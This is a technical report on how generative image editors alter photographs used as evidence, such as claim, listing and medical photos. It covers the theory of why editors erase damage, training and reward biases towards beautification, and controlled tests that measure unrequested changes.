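# Faithfulness and Beautification in AI-Edited Photographs Used as Evidence

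## Photographs as evidence and how generative editors work

An evidentiary photograph is one that someone relies on to learn the actual state of a person, object or place. For example, an insurer settles a claim from pictures of a damaged car, a buyer shortlists houses from photographs in a listing, and a doctor examines a patient's photograph of a rash, taken at home. Generative image editors take a photograph and a written request and return a new picture, in which the subject often looks better than it really did. They can now alter any of these photographs before the person relying on them sees them.

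Suppose a claimant photographs a scratched car door in a dim garage. The picture is too dark, so she types a request to brighten it and sends the result to her insurer. The edit has brightened the door but also removed the scratch. She needed no special software. Google (2026) brought editing by voice or text to Google Photos users in India in January, and Google has also added its generative model Nano Banana to the app's editor.

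Faithfulness is the degree to which an edited image preserves everything about the subject that the user did not ask to change. The claimant asked for more light, so a faithful edit would have kept the scratch and the dirt on the sill. An over-edit is any change beyond the one requested, whether or not it flatters the subject, so lengthening the scratch would also have been an over-edit. Beautification is an unrequested change that makes the subject look healthier, newer, cleaner or more attractive, such as removing the scratch. That removal was also a material change, meaning one that could alter the decision of the person relying on the photograph. Materiality depends on that decision, not on the number of pixels changed. A scratch that occupies a few hundred of twelve million pixels may be the basis for the whole claim. A faint colour shift across the entire frame may not matter to anyone,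 though it could in a photograph of a rash.

Researchers often define over-editing by where the change occurs. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for changes outside the regions that the instruction specifies. One of its examples is a portrait that the model Qwen-Image-Edit beautified when asked to add something to the picture. The part of the image that a request concerns is the target region, and everything outside it is off-target. This distinction works well for "remove the lamp" but badly for the car door. A request to brighten a photograph concerns the whole image, so nothing is off-target, and a test that measures only off-target change would not detect the missing scratch.

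An editor can also preserve too much of a photograph by returning a near-copy, an output that leaves out the requested edit. In *Localize, Don't Beautify*, Ilyosbekov (2026) tested five commercial editing configurations on previews of cosmetic surgery, and one returned near-copies for the facelift request. It kept the rest of the face intact because it changed almost nothing, so a preservation score needs a second score that measures whether the editor made the requested edit.

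### From photograph to edited picture

An instruction-based editor is a model that takes an image and a written request and returns a new image. *Instruction-based Image Editing*, a survey by Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes two main modern families. Diffusion models start from noise and remove it in steps, while autoregressive models produce an image piece by piece, each piece conditional on the ones before. Some systems combine the two. According to *Déjà-VAE*, by Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues (2026), most leading editors are latent diffusion models, which encode the photograph, generate a new picture in encoded form, and decode the result.

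An autoencoder does the encoding. It is the part of many image models that compresses a picture into a smaller code and rebuilds it, slightly altering every pixel. Its encoder *f* turns the photograph *x* into a compact grid of numbers called a latent, *z* = *f*(*x*), and its decoder *g* turns a latent back into pixels. Working on the small grid saves a great deal of computation, but it loses information. *Lossless Latent Diffusion Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that in general *g*(*f*(*x*)) ≠ *x*, and that no later step can recover what the encoder discarded. The paper reports a reconstruction quality of 34.33 decibels for the autoencoder of FLUX.2, a recent open model. That corresponds to a typical error of about 5 levels on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file, which few people would notice.

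*Beyond Plausibility* (2026) describes a test in which the older autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 encoded and decoded 110 edit targets with no editing in between. The median score for agreement with the correct appearance was 91.57, but 8 of the 110 scored below 40.

The next stage, generation, determines what happens to the scratch. He et al. describe how the current design, the diffusion transformer, handles an edit. The network works on tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent a patch of picture or a fragment of text. It takes in three sets of tokens: the request, the source photograph, and the target, which is the picture being generated. The request and the source stay fixed throughout, while the target starts as random noise. At each step, an operation called attention lets each token draw on all the others, and the network then outputs a velocity, which is a direction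 in which to move the target tokens.

Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RegionE*, give the arithmetic for three widely used editors, Step1X-Edit, FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit. In training, the system mixes a finished image *x*₀ with noise *x*₁ in varying proportions,

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*) *x*₀ + *t* *x*₁,

and the network learns to predict the difference *x*₁ − *x*₀ from the mixture. In use it begins at *t* = 1, where there is only noise, and subtracts a small multiple of the predicted difference again and again until *t* reaches 0. So at the outset the target contains nothing of the car door. The scratch appears in the result only if the network, drawing on the source tokens, draws it again, and models tend to favour clean surfaces when they redraw.

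Designs differ in how the photograph reaches the network. *VIBE* (2026) contrasts the token method with one that needs less compute, which stacks the source latent onto the noisy latent as extra channels. In *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the component that interprets the request receives only a thumbnail of the photograph, while the diffusion transformer receives the full image, up to a size limit. A hairline scratch could easily be too fine to show in the thumbnail, in which case the interpreting component would have no information about it.

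Finally, the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. It generates every pixel in the new file, including those of the garage wall, which the edit request didn't mention.

### Why the whole picture changes

This procedure does not mark which parts of the image should stay unchanged. He and colleagues write that it treats all regions of the image as "equally mutable", and they blame over-editing on this missing constraint. Chen and colleagues, who were studying speed, likewise found that the three editors use as much computation on untouched regions as on edited ones. They also found that in regions with no edit to make, the path from noise to picture is nearly straight, so a single early step already predicts the final result well. This helps explain why backgrounds usually look right.

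Libman and colleagues separated the autoencoder's errors from the generator's. They first removed the generator and encoded and decoded 179 images 25 times. With the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, quality fell by 12.48 decibels between the fifth round and the last. In other runs, they repeatedly told AI editors to keep the image unchanged. When they corrected only the autoencoder's errors or only the generator's drift, the image was almost as degraded after fifty turns as with no correction. Correcting both kept it nearly intact. One edit does far less harm than fifty, but people do refine a picture over several turns, and each turn starts from the errors of the last.

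Masking the area to edit does not necessarily protect the rest of the photograph. OpenAI's documentation page *image generation* describes masking in its GPT Image models as entirely prompt-based, meaning that the mask guides the model but the model may not follow its exact shape. According to the same page, a higher setting for "complexity", the amount of planning before rendering, can introduce unwanted changes, and the highest setting is the default. In the forum thread *Image editing / inpainting with a mask for gpt-image-1 replaces the entire image*, developers complained that a masked edit with this earlier model replaced the entire picture, and OpenAI's support staff confirmed that this was a known limitation.

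When part of an image must stay identical to the pixel, OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* recommends making a masked composite, in which only the edited target region is pasted back onto the original photograph. *PromptPack* (2026) builds this step into the editing procedure because encoding and decoding can change protected pixels even when the generator has not. Compositing does not help in the car door example because the target region is the whole frame.

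Xu and colleagues make the code exact by storing the autoencoder's error, *r* = *x* − *g*(*z*), with the latent, so that *g*(*z*) + *r* restores the photograph perfectly. They tested this on generating new images, not on editing existing ones. In an editor it could remove the errors the autoencoder introduces, but the network would still redraw the door.

### Adjusting recorded pixels

Conventional brightening instead applies a tone curve, a function that maps each recorded pixel value to a new one and is the same everywhere in the frame. Suppose the car's paint has the value 70 on the 0-to-255 scale and the scratch has the value 90. The curve 255 × (*v*/255)^0.6 turns these into 117 and 137, so the scratch is still 20 levels brighter than the paint. A crop discards the pixels beyond a line and leaves the others unchanged.

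Tone curves and crops can mislead. A steep enough curve turns both the paint and a scratch pure white, and a crop can cut the damage out of the frame. But anyone who has the original photograph and knows the rule the tool applied can work out exactly what changed, and neither tool can add paintwork that the camera did not record.

A generative editor can hallucinate, meaning that it adds plausible structures or removes real ones without support in the recorded data. In *AI Enhancement Isn’t Assistance—It’s Reconstruction, And That Changes Everything*, anlen and Cizek discuss software that sharpens old or blurred footage and insist that generated pixels are predicted, not recovered. Eric Yang, chief executive of Topaz Labs, which sells such software, told them much the same and cautioned about using it on evidence.

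Phone users may not know which kind of tool they are using, since both can respond to a request to "brighten" a photo. Zang and colleagues list tone changes, image repair and portrait enhancement, including skin refinement, as tasks for the same class of model. A request to change the tone could plausibly lead to some repair or portrait enhancement as well.

### Four ways to a misleading picture

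Some alteration happens inside the camera, before anyone edits the file. Phone image processors have always removed noise and adjusted colour and tone. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) points out that newer learned modules for digital zoom and night photography can also invent content, which the conventional steps were never designed to do. Its examples include a number plate on which the letters R and M became A and N and an 8 came to look like a B, a face whose gaze and teeth changed, and a QR code that no longer scanned after low-light enhancement. The researchers, several of them at Samsung, consider most such hallucination benign because it only makes edges and texture crisper. The photographer does not request these changes and usually cannot tell that they happened.

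The car door is an example of a second situation, the accidental over-edit. Here a person did request an edit, in good faith, but the editor changed more than she asked. She may not notice, particularly on a small screen, and she passes the picture on as true.

A disclosed alteration is one that the recipient knows about. Examples are an estate agent's picture of an empty room with furniture added, labelled as such, and an enhanced video still that the other side in a trial has received together with the original. An alteration can be disclosed in a provenance record, which is information attached to an image file about how it was captured and edited, often with a digital signature. The usefulness of a disclosure depends on its detail. A label reading "edited with AI" on the claimant's photograph would be accurate, but the insurer would not learn from it that there had been a scratch.

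Deliberate fraud differs from all of these because the requested change is itself the deception. Someone asks the editor to add a dent that never existed or to remove a damp patch from the ceiling. An editor that adds the dent and changes nothing else is perfectly faithful in the sense defined above, which makes it more useful to the fraudster. Better editors would therefore reduce accidents without reducing fraud, and could make some frauds harder to spot.

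An accidental alteration and a fraudulent one can produce the same picture, so an insurer who receives a photograph of a spotless door cannot tell from it whether the sender meant to deceive. Establishing intent requires the original file, the wording of the editing request, or testimony. A finding that a picture is AI-edited is therefore a poor basis for accusing anyone.

### Who loses

Who is harmed depends on how the photograph is used. When an editor removes damage from a claim photograph, an honest claimant loses evidence of a real loss. When it removes damage from a photograph in a car or property listing, the buyer loses and the seller gains. Smoothing a lesion can delay a patient's referral. When an editor adds damage to a claim photograph, the insurer pays for something that never happened. Because editors lean towards beautification, their accidental changes will tend to hurt people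 who need to show that something is wrong and help people who want it to look right, a difference that a single overall error rate would hide.

### The kinds of evidence

Evidence about these failures comes from studies with very different designs, and readers often cannot use a figure from one kind of study to answer a question that requires another kind.

| Kind of study | What it is good for | Where it stops |
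|---|---|---|
| Theory | Explaining why a model trained in a certain way should lose damage | Gives no failure rate for a real product |
| Controlled tests | Measuring unrequested changes against a known original | Cover only the chosen images, requests and model versions |
| Audits | Finding altered pictures in actual use, for instance in listings | Often lack the original, and miss edits that leave no visible sign |
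| Surveys | Learning what people do, admit to or worry about | Depend on memory, candour and the wording of questions |
| Clinical research | Showing whether an altered picture changes a diagnosis or measurement | Results hold for particular conditions, patients and devices |
| Case reports | Proving that a failure has happened, and how | Say nothing about how often |
| Detector trials | Estimating how often a detector misses edits or accuses genuine pictures | Performance can collapse on a new editor or a recompressed file |
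| Training experiments | Testing whether a change in training makes an editor more faithful | Gains may not carry over to other subjects or requests |

Many training experiments use a reward model, which scores another model's outputs so that the other model can be trained to score higher. If attractive pictures get higher scores, training will push the editor towards producing them.

In Ilyosbekov's controlled test, the most common failure was generic beautification, with smoothed skin, brightened teeth and slightly enlarged eyes. He could measure unrequested change because he had every original. The study was sound but narrow, since the faces were synthetic, each condition produced a single output, and no surgeon rated the results. Detectors can also succeed in trials for the wrong reason. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) shows that many detectors that seemed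 to recognise generated content were responding to the faint trace that the autoencoder leaves over the whole image, and that they failed once the original background was restored.

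## Theory: why image models remove damage and blemishes

When an image-editing model redraws a car door, it fills any patch that the photograph doesn't clearly show with whatever its training made likely. Training can favour clean surfaces because most photographs show intact things, and many of the examples used to teach editing pair a defect with its removal. Human raters also prefer attractive pictures, and models trained on their ratings give such pictures higher scores. Compression also removes details as small as a hairline scratch. Researchers have proved part of this account mathematically and tested another part on faces, but much of it is still conjecture for damage to objects.

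### A blurred streak on a car panel

Suppose a photograph of a car panel is so blurred that a scratch and a harmless reflection look much alike. It shows a dark streak, which is five times as likely to appear if the panel is scratched as if it isn't. The probability of a scratch also depends on how common scratches are among such panels. If 2% of them are scratched, the odds before anyone looks at the streak are 2 to 98. The streak multiplies those odds by five, which makes them 10 to 98, a probability of about 9%. Among collision claims, where perhaps 50% of panels are scratched, the odds start at 1 to 1, and an identical photograph raises them to 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%.

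A restoration model takes its base rate from its training images, in which scratched panels are presumably rare. What it does with a probability of 9% depends on its design:

- A restorer that returns the likeliest image always deletes the scratch, because "no scratch" has a probability of 91%.
- A restorer that samples picks one of the possible images at random, in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the scratch about one time in eleven.
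- A restorer that averages blends all the possible images, weighted by probability. If a real scratch would be 50 levels darker than the paint, it leaves a trace about 5 levels darker, which a claims handler could easily take for shading.

Sampling produces the right overall number of scratches but puts many of them on the wrong panels. Of 1,000 panels with such a streak, about 93 have real scratches, and the sampling restorer also returns about 93 scratched panels. Only about 9 panels are in both groups, so the restorer deletes 84 real scratches and draws 84 new ones on intact paint. It does worse on collision claims because it still uses the 2% rate. About 833 of 1,000 streaks in those claims are scratches, and it deletes about 756 of them.

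The likeliest-image rule can delete damage even when most panels are damaged. Intact panels look much alike, but scratches can take many shapes. If the 83% is spread evenly over a hundred possible scratches, each has a probability below 1%, and the intact panel, at 17%, is the most likely single image. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) showed a similar effect with handwritten digits. They assembled pictures from small tiles, drawn from a pool of 54,000 digits and 5,400 blanks, added noise, and computed the most likely original. As the noise increased, the restored pictures became mostly blank, although only one in eleven tiles in the pool was blank. The blanks were all alike, so a blank was more likely than any single digit image.

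### The perception-distortion trade-off

The main result of the same paper applies to image restoration in general, including removing noise or blur, enlarging small images and filling gaps. The algorithm receives only a degraded version *y* of an original image *x* and produces an estimate *x̂* of the original. Distortion is the average dissimilarity between the original and the estimate, E[Δ(*x*, *x̂*)], where Δ can be any measure that is never negative and is zero for identical images. The most common choice is the mean squared error, the average of the squared pixel differences.

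Perceptual quality is the degree to which restored images look like real photographs, whether or not they resemble their originals. Blau and Michaeli define it as a distance *d*(*p*ₓ, *p*ₓ̂) between the statistical distributions of natural and restored images, so a lower value is better. If *d* is the total variation distance, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. An ideal observer trying to tell real photographs from restored ones would then have a success rate of ½ + ½*d*, which is no better than guessing when the distributions are identical.

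The theorem concerns the best perceptual quality that any algorithm can reach when its distortion may not exceed a limit *D*:

*P*(*D*) = min *d*(*p*ₓ, *p*ₓ̂) subject to E[Δ(*x*, *x̂*)] ≤ *D*.

Blau and Michaeli prove that *P*(*D*) never rises as *D* grows and that, for most common distances, the curve is convex. An algorithm above the curve can become both more accurate and more natural-looking, but one on the sloping part of the curve must give up some of one quality to gain more of the other. Near either end of the curve, a small further gain in the stronger quality requires a large loss in the weaker one. The proof holds for every distortion measure, so a better definition of similarity can reduce the conflict but cannot remove it.

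A restorer can achieve perfect perceptual quality with at most twice the minimum mean squared error, and sampling from the possible originals gives exactly twice the minimum. The streak example shows why the factor is two. A scratch counts as 1 and intact paint as 0, and the probability of a scratch is *p* = 5/54. The averaging restorer always outputs *p*, so its mean squared error is the variance, *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.084, the lowest possible. The sampling restorer's output and the truth are independent draws from the same distribution, so their mean squared difference is twice the variance, 0.168.

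A more natural-looking restoration can therefore be less accurate. The averaging restorer's faint smear looks like neither a scratched panel nor an intact one, so an observer can tell it is artificial, yet it is closest to the truth on average. The sampling restorer always produces a sharp, believable panel, but it is wrong about 168 panels in 1,000, and the insurer cannot tell from its output that the evidence was weak.

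Test results have matched the theory fairly closely. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 methods of enlarging photographs fourfold, and none had both the lowest distortion and the best perceptual quality. The most natural-looking methods had nearly √2 times the lowest root-mean-square error, or nearly twice the squared error.

### Small details lost in compression

An autoencoder also has to rebuild an image from incomplete information. In information theory, the function *D*(*R*) gives the lowest average distortion possible with a code of *R* bits. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) explains how Blau and Michaeli added perceptual quality to this formula, producing a three-way trade-off between code size, accuracy and natural appearance. According to *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022), a lossy system that minimises distortion alone will not reproduce the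 distribution of real images. If its images must also look realistic, the system has to add detail that the code does not contain.

Thin scratches are especially easy to lose because erasing them barely changes the usual training measures. The FLUX.2 autoencoder's typical error of about 5 levels corresponds to a mean squared error of about 24. If a scratch covers 300 pixels of a 12-megapixel photograph and differs from the surrounding paint by 20 levels, erasing it adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error (300 × 20² / 12,000,000). Zang and colleagues list other terms developers can add to the training objective, such as an adversarial term that rewards realism. That term does not protect the scratch either, since intact paint looks as real as scratched paint.

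Lost detail biases the image towards clean paint only when the decoder or generator fills the gap with what is common in its training images. Compression alone may blur a scratch, break it up or leave it as a smudge, and a low reconstruction score does not distinguish between these outcomes.

### When the damage is plainly visible

Blau and Michaeli's theorem applies only when no method could recover the original exactly. That condition holds for old footage, heavily blurred images and [scans rebuilt from sparse measurements], but not for a sharp, well-lit close-up of a scratch.

 

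Suppose the mark in such a close-up is 10,000 times more likely to appear if there is a scratch than if there is none. Even with a base rate of 2%, the odds of a scratch become 10,000 to 49, a probability of 99.5%. The restorer that picks the most likely image now keeps the scratch, the one that samples almost always keeps it, and the one that averages shows it at nearly full strength. Rarity in the training images therefore cannot explain why a detail this clear is lost. It also cannot easily explain why an editor given a request about the jawline also smooths a clearly visible forehead, as Ilyosbekov observed.

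Some editing methods lose information because they add noise to the photograph and then remove it under the guidance of the request. *Editing on the Generative Manifold* (Hu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that more noise gives the editor more freedom to change the image but makes the result less faithful. (The paper describes its benchmark tables as "hypothetical but realistic", so only its theory is useful.) With enough noise, a sharp scratch becomes an ambiguous streak, and the base rate matters again. Editors that supply the source photograph as separate tokens do not have this problem, because the encoded source stays available at every step. If such an editor removes a large, clear scratch, the more likely cause is that it has learned to treat a picture without the scratch as the better output, possibly from its editing examples or its rewards.

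### Editing pairs that teach repair

Developers train image-editing models on before-and-after pairs of images, each with an instruction. In *Unlocking the Potential of Image Editing via Concept Scaling and Dense Supervision*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 12 million pairs from a library of 1,028 kinds of edit. The library's "Detail Refinement" group has 22 entries, including "Remove scratches", "Repair damage", "Remove rust", "Remove mold" and "Repair peeling paint", and none that adds damage. A separate group for faces includes automatic skin smoothing and the removal of acne and blemishes. A few entries elsewhere do the opposite, such as weathering a material or turning an object into rusty metal.

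The term "image repair" may add to the problem. Zang and colleagues define it as correcting degradations, such as blur, noise and watermarks, to improve an image's overall quality. A scratch on an old print is a degradation of the picture, but a scratch on a photographed car door is damage to the car itself. The two can look alike in pixels, so a model that has learned to repair the first may also repair the second.

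However, these pairs include instructions, so a model that learned them perfectly would remove scratches only on request. Scratch removal could still spread to other requests in at least two ways. Words such as "restore", "enhance" and "improve" don't specify what to change. The "after" images also come from other editing models and can contain changes that nobody requested. Cui and colleagues filter their pairs with questions written for each edit. In a trial on 1,000 samples, this filter caught 146 of 167 faulty edits, while a generic check caught 95. But a question about whether a new hat sits properly may not reveal that the skin below it has become smoother. Zang and colleagues describe cruder filters that compare the two images by overall similarity and average pixel difference, which removing a scratch would hardly affect.

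Grading rules for training data reflect a similar preference. In *ScaleEdit-12M* (2026), the rubric for beautification edits gives the top quality mark to results with "clean textures" and "smooth, refined details", and the lowest to plastic-looking or heavily airbrushed skin. It therefore rewards subtle smoothing, which is harder to notice in a photograph used as evidence than crude smoothing.

Training also encourages models to preserve detail, because most edits change only a small part of the picture and most of the training signal rewards copying the rest. Cui and colleagues regard this as inefficient and combine several edits in each training pair, so that the model uses more of its capacity to make changes and less to preserve the background. Their average benchmark score rose from 3.60 to 3.75 with 5 million training pairs, but that average does not show whether the model kept small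 defects.

Repair pairs could plausibly influence how an editor handles unrelated requests, but Cui and colleagues did not test this. They varied the number of edit types from 10 to 1,000, not the share of pairs that remove damage. Isolating the effect would require training the same editor with and without those pairs, then asking both versions for an unrelated edit, such as brightening the photo.

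### Judges that count scratches as faults

After learning from pairs, many editors undergo further training against a reward model. *VIEScore* (2023) introduced an influential way of grading their output, in which a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, scores each picture according to written instructions. One score is for artifacts, and the instructions list scratches among them, alongside distortion, watermarks and blurred faces. For this score, the model receives only the finished picture. That choice had a sound basis, because when GPT-4V also received the inputs, the correlation between its quality scores for edits and those of human raters fell from 0.43 to 0.23. But without the original, the model cannot distinguish a scratch that was already on the door from one that the editor added.

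A separate over-editing score compares the edited picture with the original, so it could penalise the deletion if the judge notices it. *VIEScore* reports that the judge models often missed small edits and took the two pictures to be identical.

*EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted this scheme to train an editor, OmniGen2. The reward is √(*SC* × *PQ*), where *SC* measures how well the edit follows the request and preserves the rest of the image, and *PQ* measures how the output looks on its own. Both run from 0 to 25. Suppose a faithful edit scores 20 for *SC* but only 16 for *PQ*, because the judge misclassifies a real scratch as an artifact. Its reward is 17.9. An edit that erases the scratch scores 20 for *PQ*, and if the judge misses the deletion, its reward is 20. If the judge detects the deletion and cuts *SC* to 12, the reward drops to 15.5, below that of the faithful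 edit.

One failure that Luo and colleagues describe suggests that the reward model may miss small changes. Asked to make a man handsome, the editor subtly smoothed his skin. The reward model reported "no visible difference" and gave the edit zero. If nobody had requested the smoothing, the same error would have let it pass without penalty.

Even a slight preference in the reward can matter. The training method generates 12 versions of each edit and calculates how many standard deviations each reward is from the group's average. If 11 versions tie and one scores higher by any amount, its reward is more than three standard deviations above the average. *VIEScore2* (2026), a newer grading system, instructs the judge to mark problem areas on a grid and to count wrongly altered regions as problems. This could help, though the judge must still notice the alteration.

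### Experiments on preference training

The clearest evidence on human taste concerns faces. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank sets of four faces and then rate how attractive each face was. The participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Between two real photographs, they tended to rank the more attractive face higher, even when asked to judge image fidelity. The tendency was stronger when they were asked to rank by aesthetic preference.

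Reward models showed the same bias. The researchers altered 40 facial attributes one at a time and measured how each change affected the scores. In four of five models trained on human preferences, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score, from 0.49 to 0.68. Two scoring models without such training did not show this pattern, which suggests the bias comes from the preference data. Faces also became more attractive over three rounds of training against a preference model. When the researchers asked the generator PixArt-α for an unattractive face and then optimised the result for the preference score, its measured attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

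This is good evidence that preference rewards cause models to beautify the faces they generate, but the strength of the bias varies. Among faces generated by the recent FLUX.2, attractiveness correlated with reward at only 0.07 to 0.19. Mannering and colleagues studied newly generated faces, not edited photographs, and did not measure what happened to scars or blemishes. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) adds that reward models give higher scores to images with the demographic features that dominate their training data. Those tests concerned demographic traits, but a similar preference for intact panels over scratched ones would be unsurprising.

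Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the best comparison for texture in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*. They cite earlier findings that reward models give higher scores to smooth images with little detail, and they trained the same generator, FLUX.1-dev, against one preference model in several ways. Human evaluators rated the realism of 8.2% of the original generator's images as excellent. This share fell to between 5.3% and 5.9% after three of the four ordinary kinds of training and was 8.3% after the other, while the preference model's scores rose in all four cases. Training with a reward adjusted to favour realistic images raised the share to 38.9%. Preference training can therefore make pictures look less real, but the outcome depends heavily on how developers use the reward.

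Only one of these experiments involved both editors and blemishes. *BeautyGRPO* (2026) trained FLUX Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit with a reward for attractive retouching, and Qwen-Image-Edit then removed blemishes more cleanly than a version trained without that reward. Because the task was retouching, the result shows that a reward can teach an editor to remove blemishes but leaves open whether the editor would do so when asked for a different edit. Any effect of preference training on rust, dents and scratched paint is extrapolated from results on faces and general texture. Testing it would require giving two copies of one editor, only one of them trained on preferences, photographs of damaged objects and requests for edits unrelated to the damage.

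## Controlled tests: what editors change without being asked

In a controlled test, a researcher keeps the original photograph, sends it to an editor with a known request, and measures how the result differs. This gives the most direct evidence of over-editing, because nobody has to guess what the subject looked like. The recent tests all found changes that were not requested. Their estimates of the size of those changes differ, partly because they measure different things. Most of the tests used pictures of faces.

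### Comparing an edit with its original

The original and edited pictures must line up before they can be compared. Editors often return an image at a different size or with the subject slightly shifted, which would make a pixel-by-pixel comparison show differences along every edge. For *From Masks to Pixels and Meaning*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 420,000 original and edited pairs for training and testing detectors. To align each pair, they look for distinctive points that appear in both pictures, estimate the change of perspective that maps one set onto the other, and warp the edited picture to match the original.

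The next step is to mark the target region. *GIE-Bench* (Qian, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a chain of models. A language model extracts the object from the request, such as "the green bus", a detector draws a box around it, and a segmentation model traces its outline. People then check the outline. The edit should leave everything outside it unchanged.

The last step is to measure the change inside and outside the outline. Shang and colleagues take the absolute difference at each pixel, *D* = |original − edited|, and count the pixel as changed if *D* exceeds a threshold τ. A low threshold counts slight colour shifts along with real alterations. Raising it excludes those shifts but also misses changes to faint damage. The scratch on the car door was 20 levels brighter than the paint, so a threshold of 25 would miss its removal.

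These difference maps rarely match the outline. Shang and colleagues found many untouched pixels inside the target region and visible changes outside it, such as halos of altered light and colours bleeding into the surroundings. They also report that editors commonly change almost nothing, repaint large areas of the picture, or make a different edit from the one requested. They filtered such pictures out of the collection, so the collection can't be used to measure how often each failure happens.

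### Why whole-image scores mislead

Many tests skip the outline and compare the pictures as a whole. The usual measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which restates the mean squared error (MSE) on a logarithmic scale. For ordinary images with values from 0 to 255,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE).

The unit is the decibel, and a higher value means the pictures are more alike. Each increase of 10 decibels means a tenfold reduction in squared error.

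Suppose one editor erases a scratch from an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels. The scratch covers 800 pixels and differs from the paint by 60 levels, so the mean squared error is 800 × 60² / 1,048,576, or about 2.75, and the PSNR is about 43.7 decibels. A second editor keeps the scratch but makes every pixel 10 levels brighter. Its mean squared error is 100 and its PSNR is about 28.1 decibels. The first editor scores more than 15 decibels better even though it erased the evidence.

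Measuring a smaller area helps rank the two edits correctly. In a 128-by-128-pixel window that contains the whole scratch, the erasure scores about 25.7 decibels, while the brightening still scores 28.1. The erasure now scores worse, as it should, but only because somebody chose the window that contains the damage.

Other common measures have related weaknesses. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares patterns of brightness and contrast in small windows and equals 1 for identical pictures. Uniform brightening barely lowers it, which is an advantage here, but the score is averaged over the whole picture, so losing a scratch has little effect on it, as with PSNR. CLIP similarity compares numerical summaries of the two pictures produced by a neural network trained to match images with captions. A caption such as "a red car in a garage" fits the picture with or without the scratch, so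 the two summaries may hardly differ.

Qian and colleagues point out that whole-image similarity also gives a perfect score to an unedited picture. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Preservation and Modification*, tested existing measures on a good edit and two bad ones. One bad edit was the original with noise added, and the other was a new picture generated from the instruction alone. The measures tended to score one of the bad edits higher than the good one.

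Li and colleagues then built a measure that treats the target region and the rest of the picture separately. It checks whether the edited object has the right size and position, whether the change inside the region matches the request, and how much the remaining pixels differ from the original. It agreed with human ratings better than earlier measures did. However, it combines the parts into a single score, so carrying out the request well can offset damage to the background. For photographs used as evidence, it is safer to report the two results separately, as Qian and colleagues do.

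### Results on general photographs

GIE-Bench contains 1,080 edit requests for 856 photographs in 20 categories, including vehicles, furniture and buildings as well as faces. Qian and colleagues checked whether an editor had carried out a request by having GPT-4o answer a multiple-choice question about the edited image, such as what colour the mug is. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 made 85% of the requested changes, and the next best editor, OmniGen, made 61%.

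GPT-Image-1 did much worse at leaving the rest of the picture alone. Its average SSIM outside the target was 0.57, against 0.96 for the editor OneDiffusion. But OneDiffusion carried out only 30% of the requests, so some of its advantage probably comes from pictures it barely changed. GPT-Image-1 also had one of the highest CLIP similarities outside the target, 0.95. Its low SSIM and high CLIP similarity together suggest that it kept the background objects but redrew them with different textures, lighting and positions.

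Human raters scored 100 of the examples for preservation, though GPT-Image-1 was not yet available for that part. Ranking the editors by CLIP similarity came closest to the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.83 for squared error. This is a weak reason to prefer CLIP similarity for evidence, because a person glancing at a background could overlook a missing hairline scratch, just as CLIP similarity could.

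Newer editors seem to preserve more. In *SR-Edit* (2026), Qwen-Image-Edit scored 0.87 for SSIM outside the edited area before the researchers applied their own method for protecting that area. The older editor InstructPix2Pix scored 0.76 in the same study and 0.75 in GIE-Bench, so the two studies' figures may be roughly comparable. Neither study counted how many of the changes were material.

Another kind of test checks whether requested changes appear in the wrong place. Mun, Nam and colleagues (2024) call this attribute leakage in *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing*. In one of their examples, the request is to turn a yellow pepper into a red pumpkin and a red pepper into a golden apple. An unmentioned green pepper also turns golden, which is leakage outside the targets. The golden apple takes on some of the pumpkin's red, which is leakage between targets.

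Mun and colleagues' test set, ALE-Bench, measures the first kind by blanking out all the targets and computing the CLIP similarity between the rest of the image and the description of each new object. A high score means that the background resembles one of the new objects, such as a pumpkin. The score can detect spilled colours and materials, but removing a scratch would not raise it, because a clean car door looks no more like a pumpkin than a scratched one does. The set is also narrow, with 3,000 editing tasks on only 20 images, and they tested older diffusion methods.

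### Five commercial editors and two cosmetic requests

Ilyosbekov ran the most useful test of recent commercial products. He tested GPT Image 2.6 in its quality tier (Sunburst) and its fast tier (Flare), Nano Banana 2.1, Seedream 5.0 Pro and FLUX 3. Eight synthetic faces each supplied two inputs, one for a jaw and neck facelift and one for reshaping the nose. He gave each input to each editor under two conditions. In the prompt-only condition he used the editor's output unaltered, and in the other he made a masked composite.

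Two extra runs that chained both procedures brought the total to 162 attempted edits. He could score 151 of them. The other 11 failed because the face-recognition software found no face. Ten of those failures came from the same input, which left 15 inputs for the main analysis.

He measured change as a distance in CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances are meant to look roughly equally large to the eye. ΔE_tgt is the average colour change inside the target region, and ΔE_off is the average change in a part of the face that the request should not affect, mainly the forehead, brows and eyes. The localization ratio combines them:

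loc = ΔE_tgt / (ΔE_tgt + ΔE_off).

A value of 1 means all the measured change fell inside the target, and 0.5 means the protected area changed as much as the target.

The median ratio was 0.682 for the prompt-only edits and 0.989 for the composites. When he compared the two conditions for the same face, request and editor, the median gain was 0.315, with a 95% interval of 0.279 to 0.366. The median change in the protected area fell from 3.14 to 0.04, while the change in the target fell only from 6.6 to 6.1. The two pictures in each pair were generated separately, so they can also differ by chance, but the gain is far too consistent for chance to explain.

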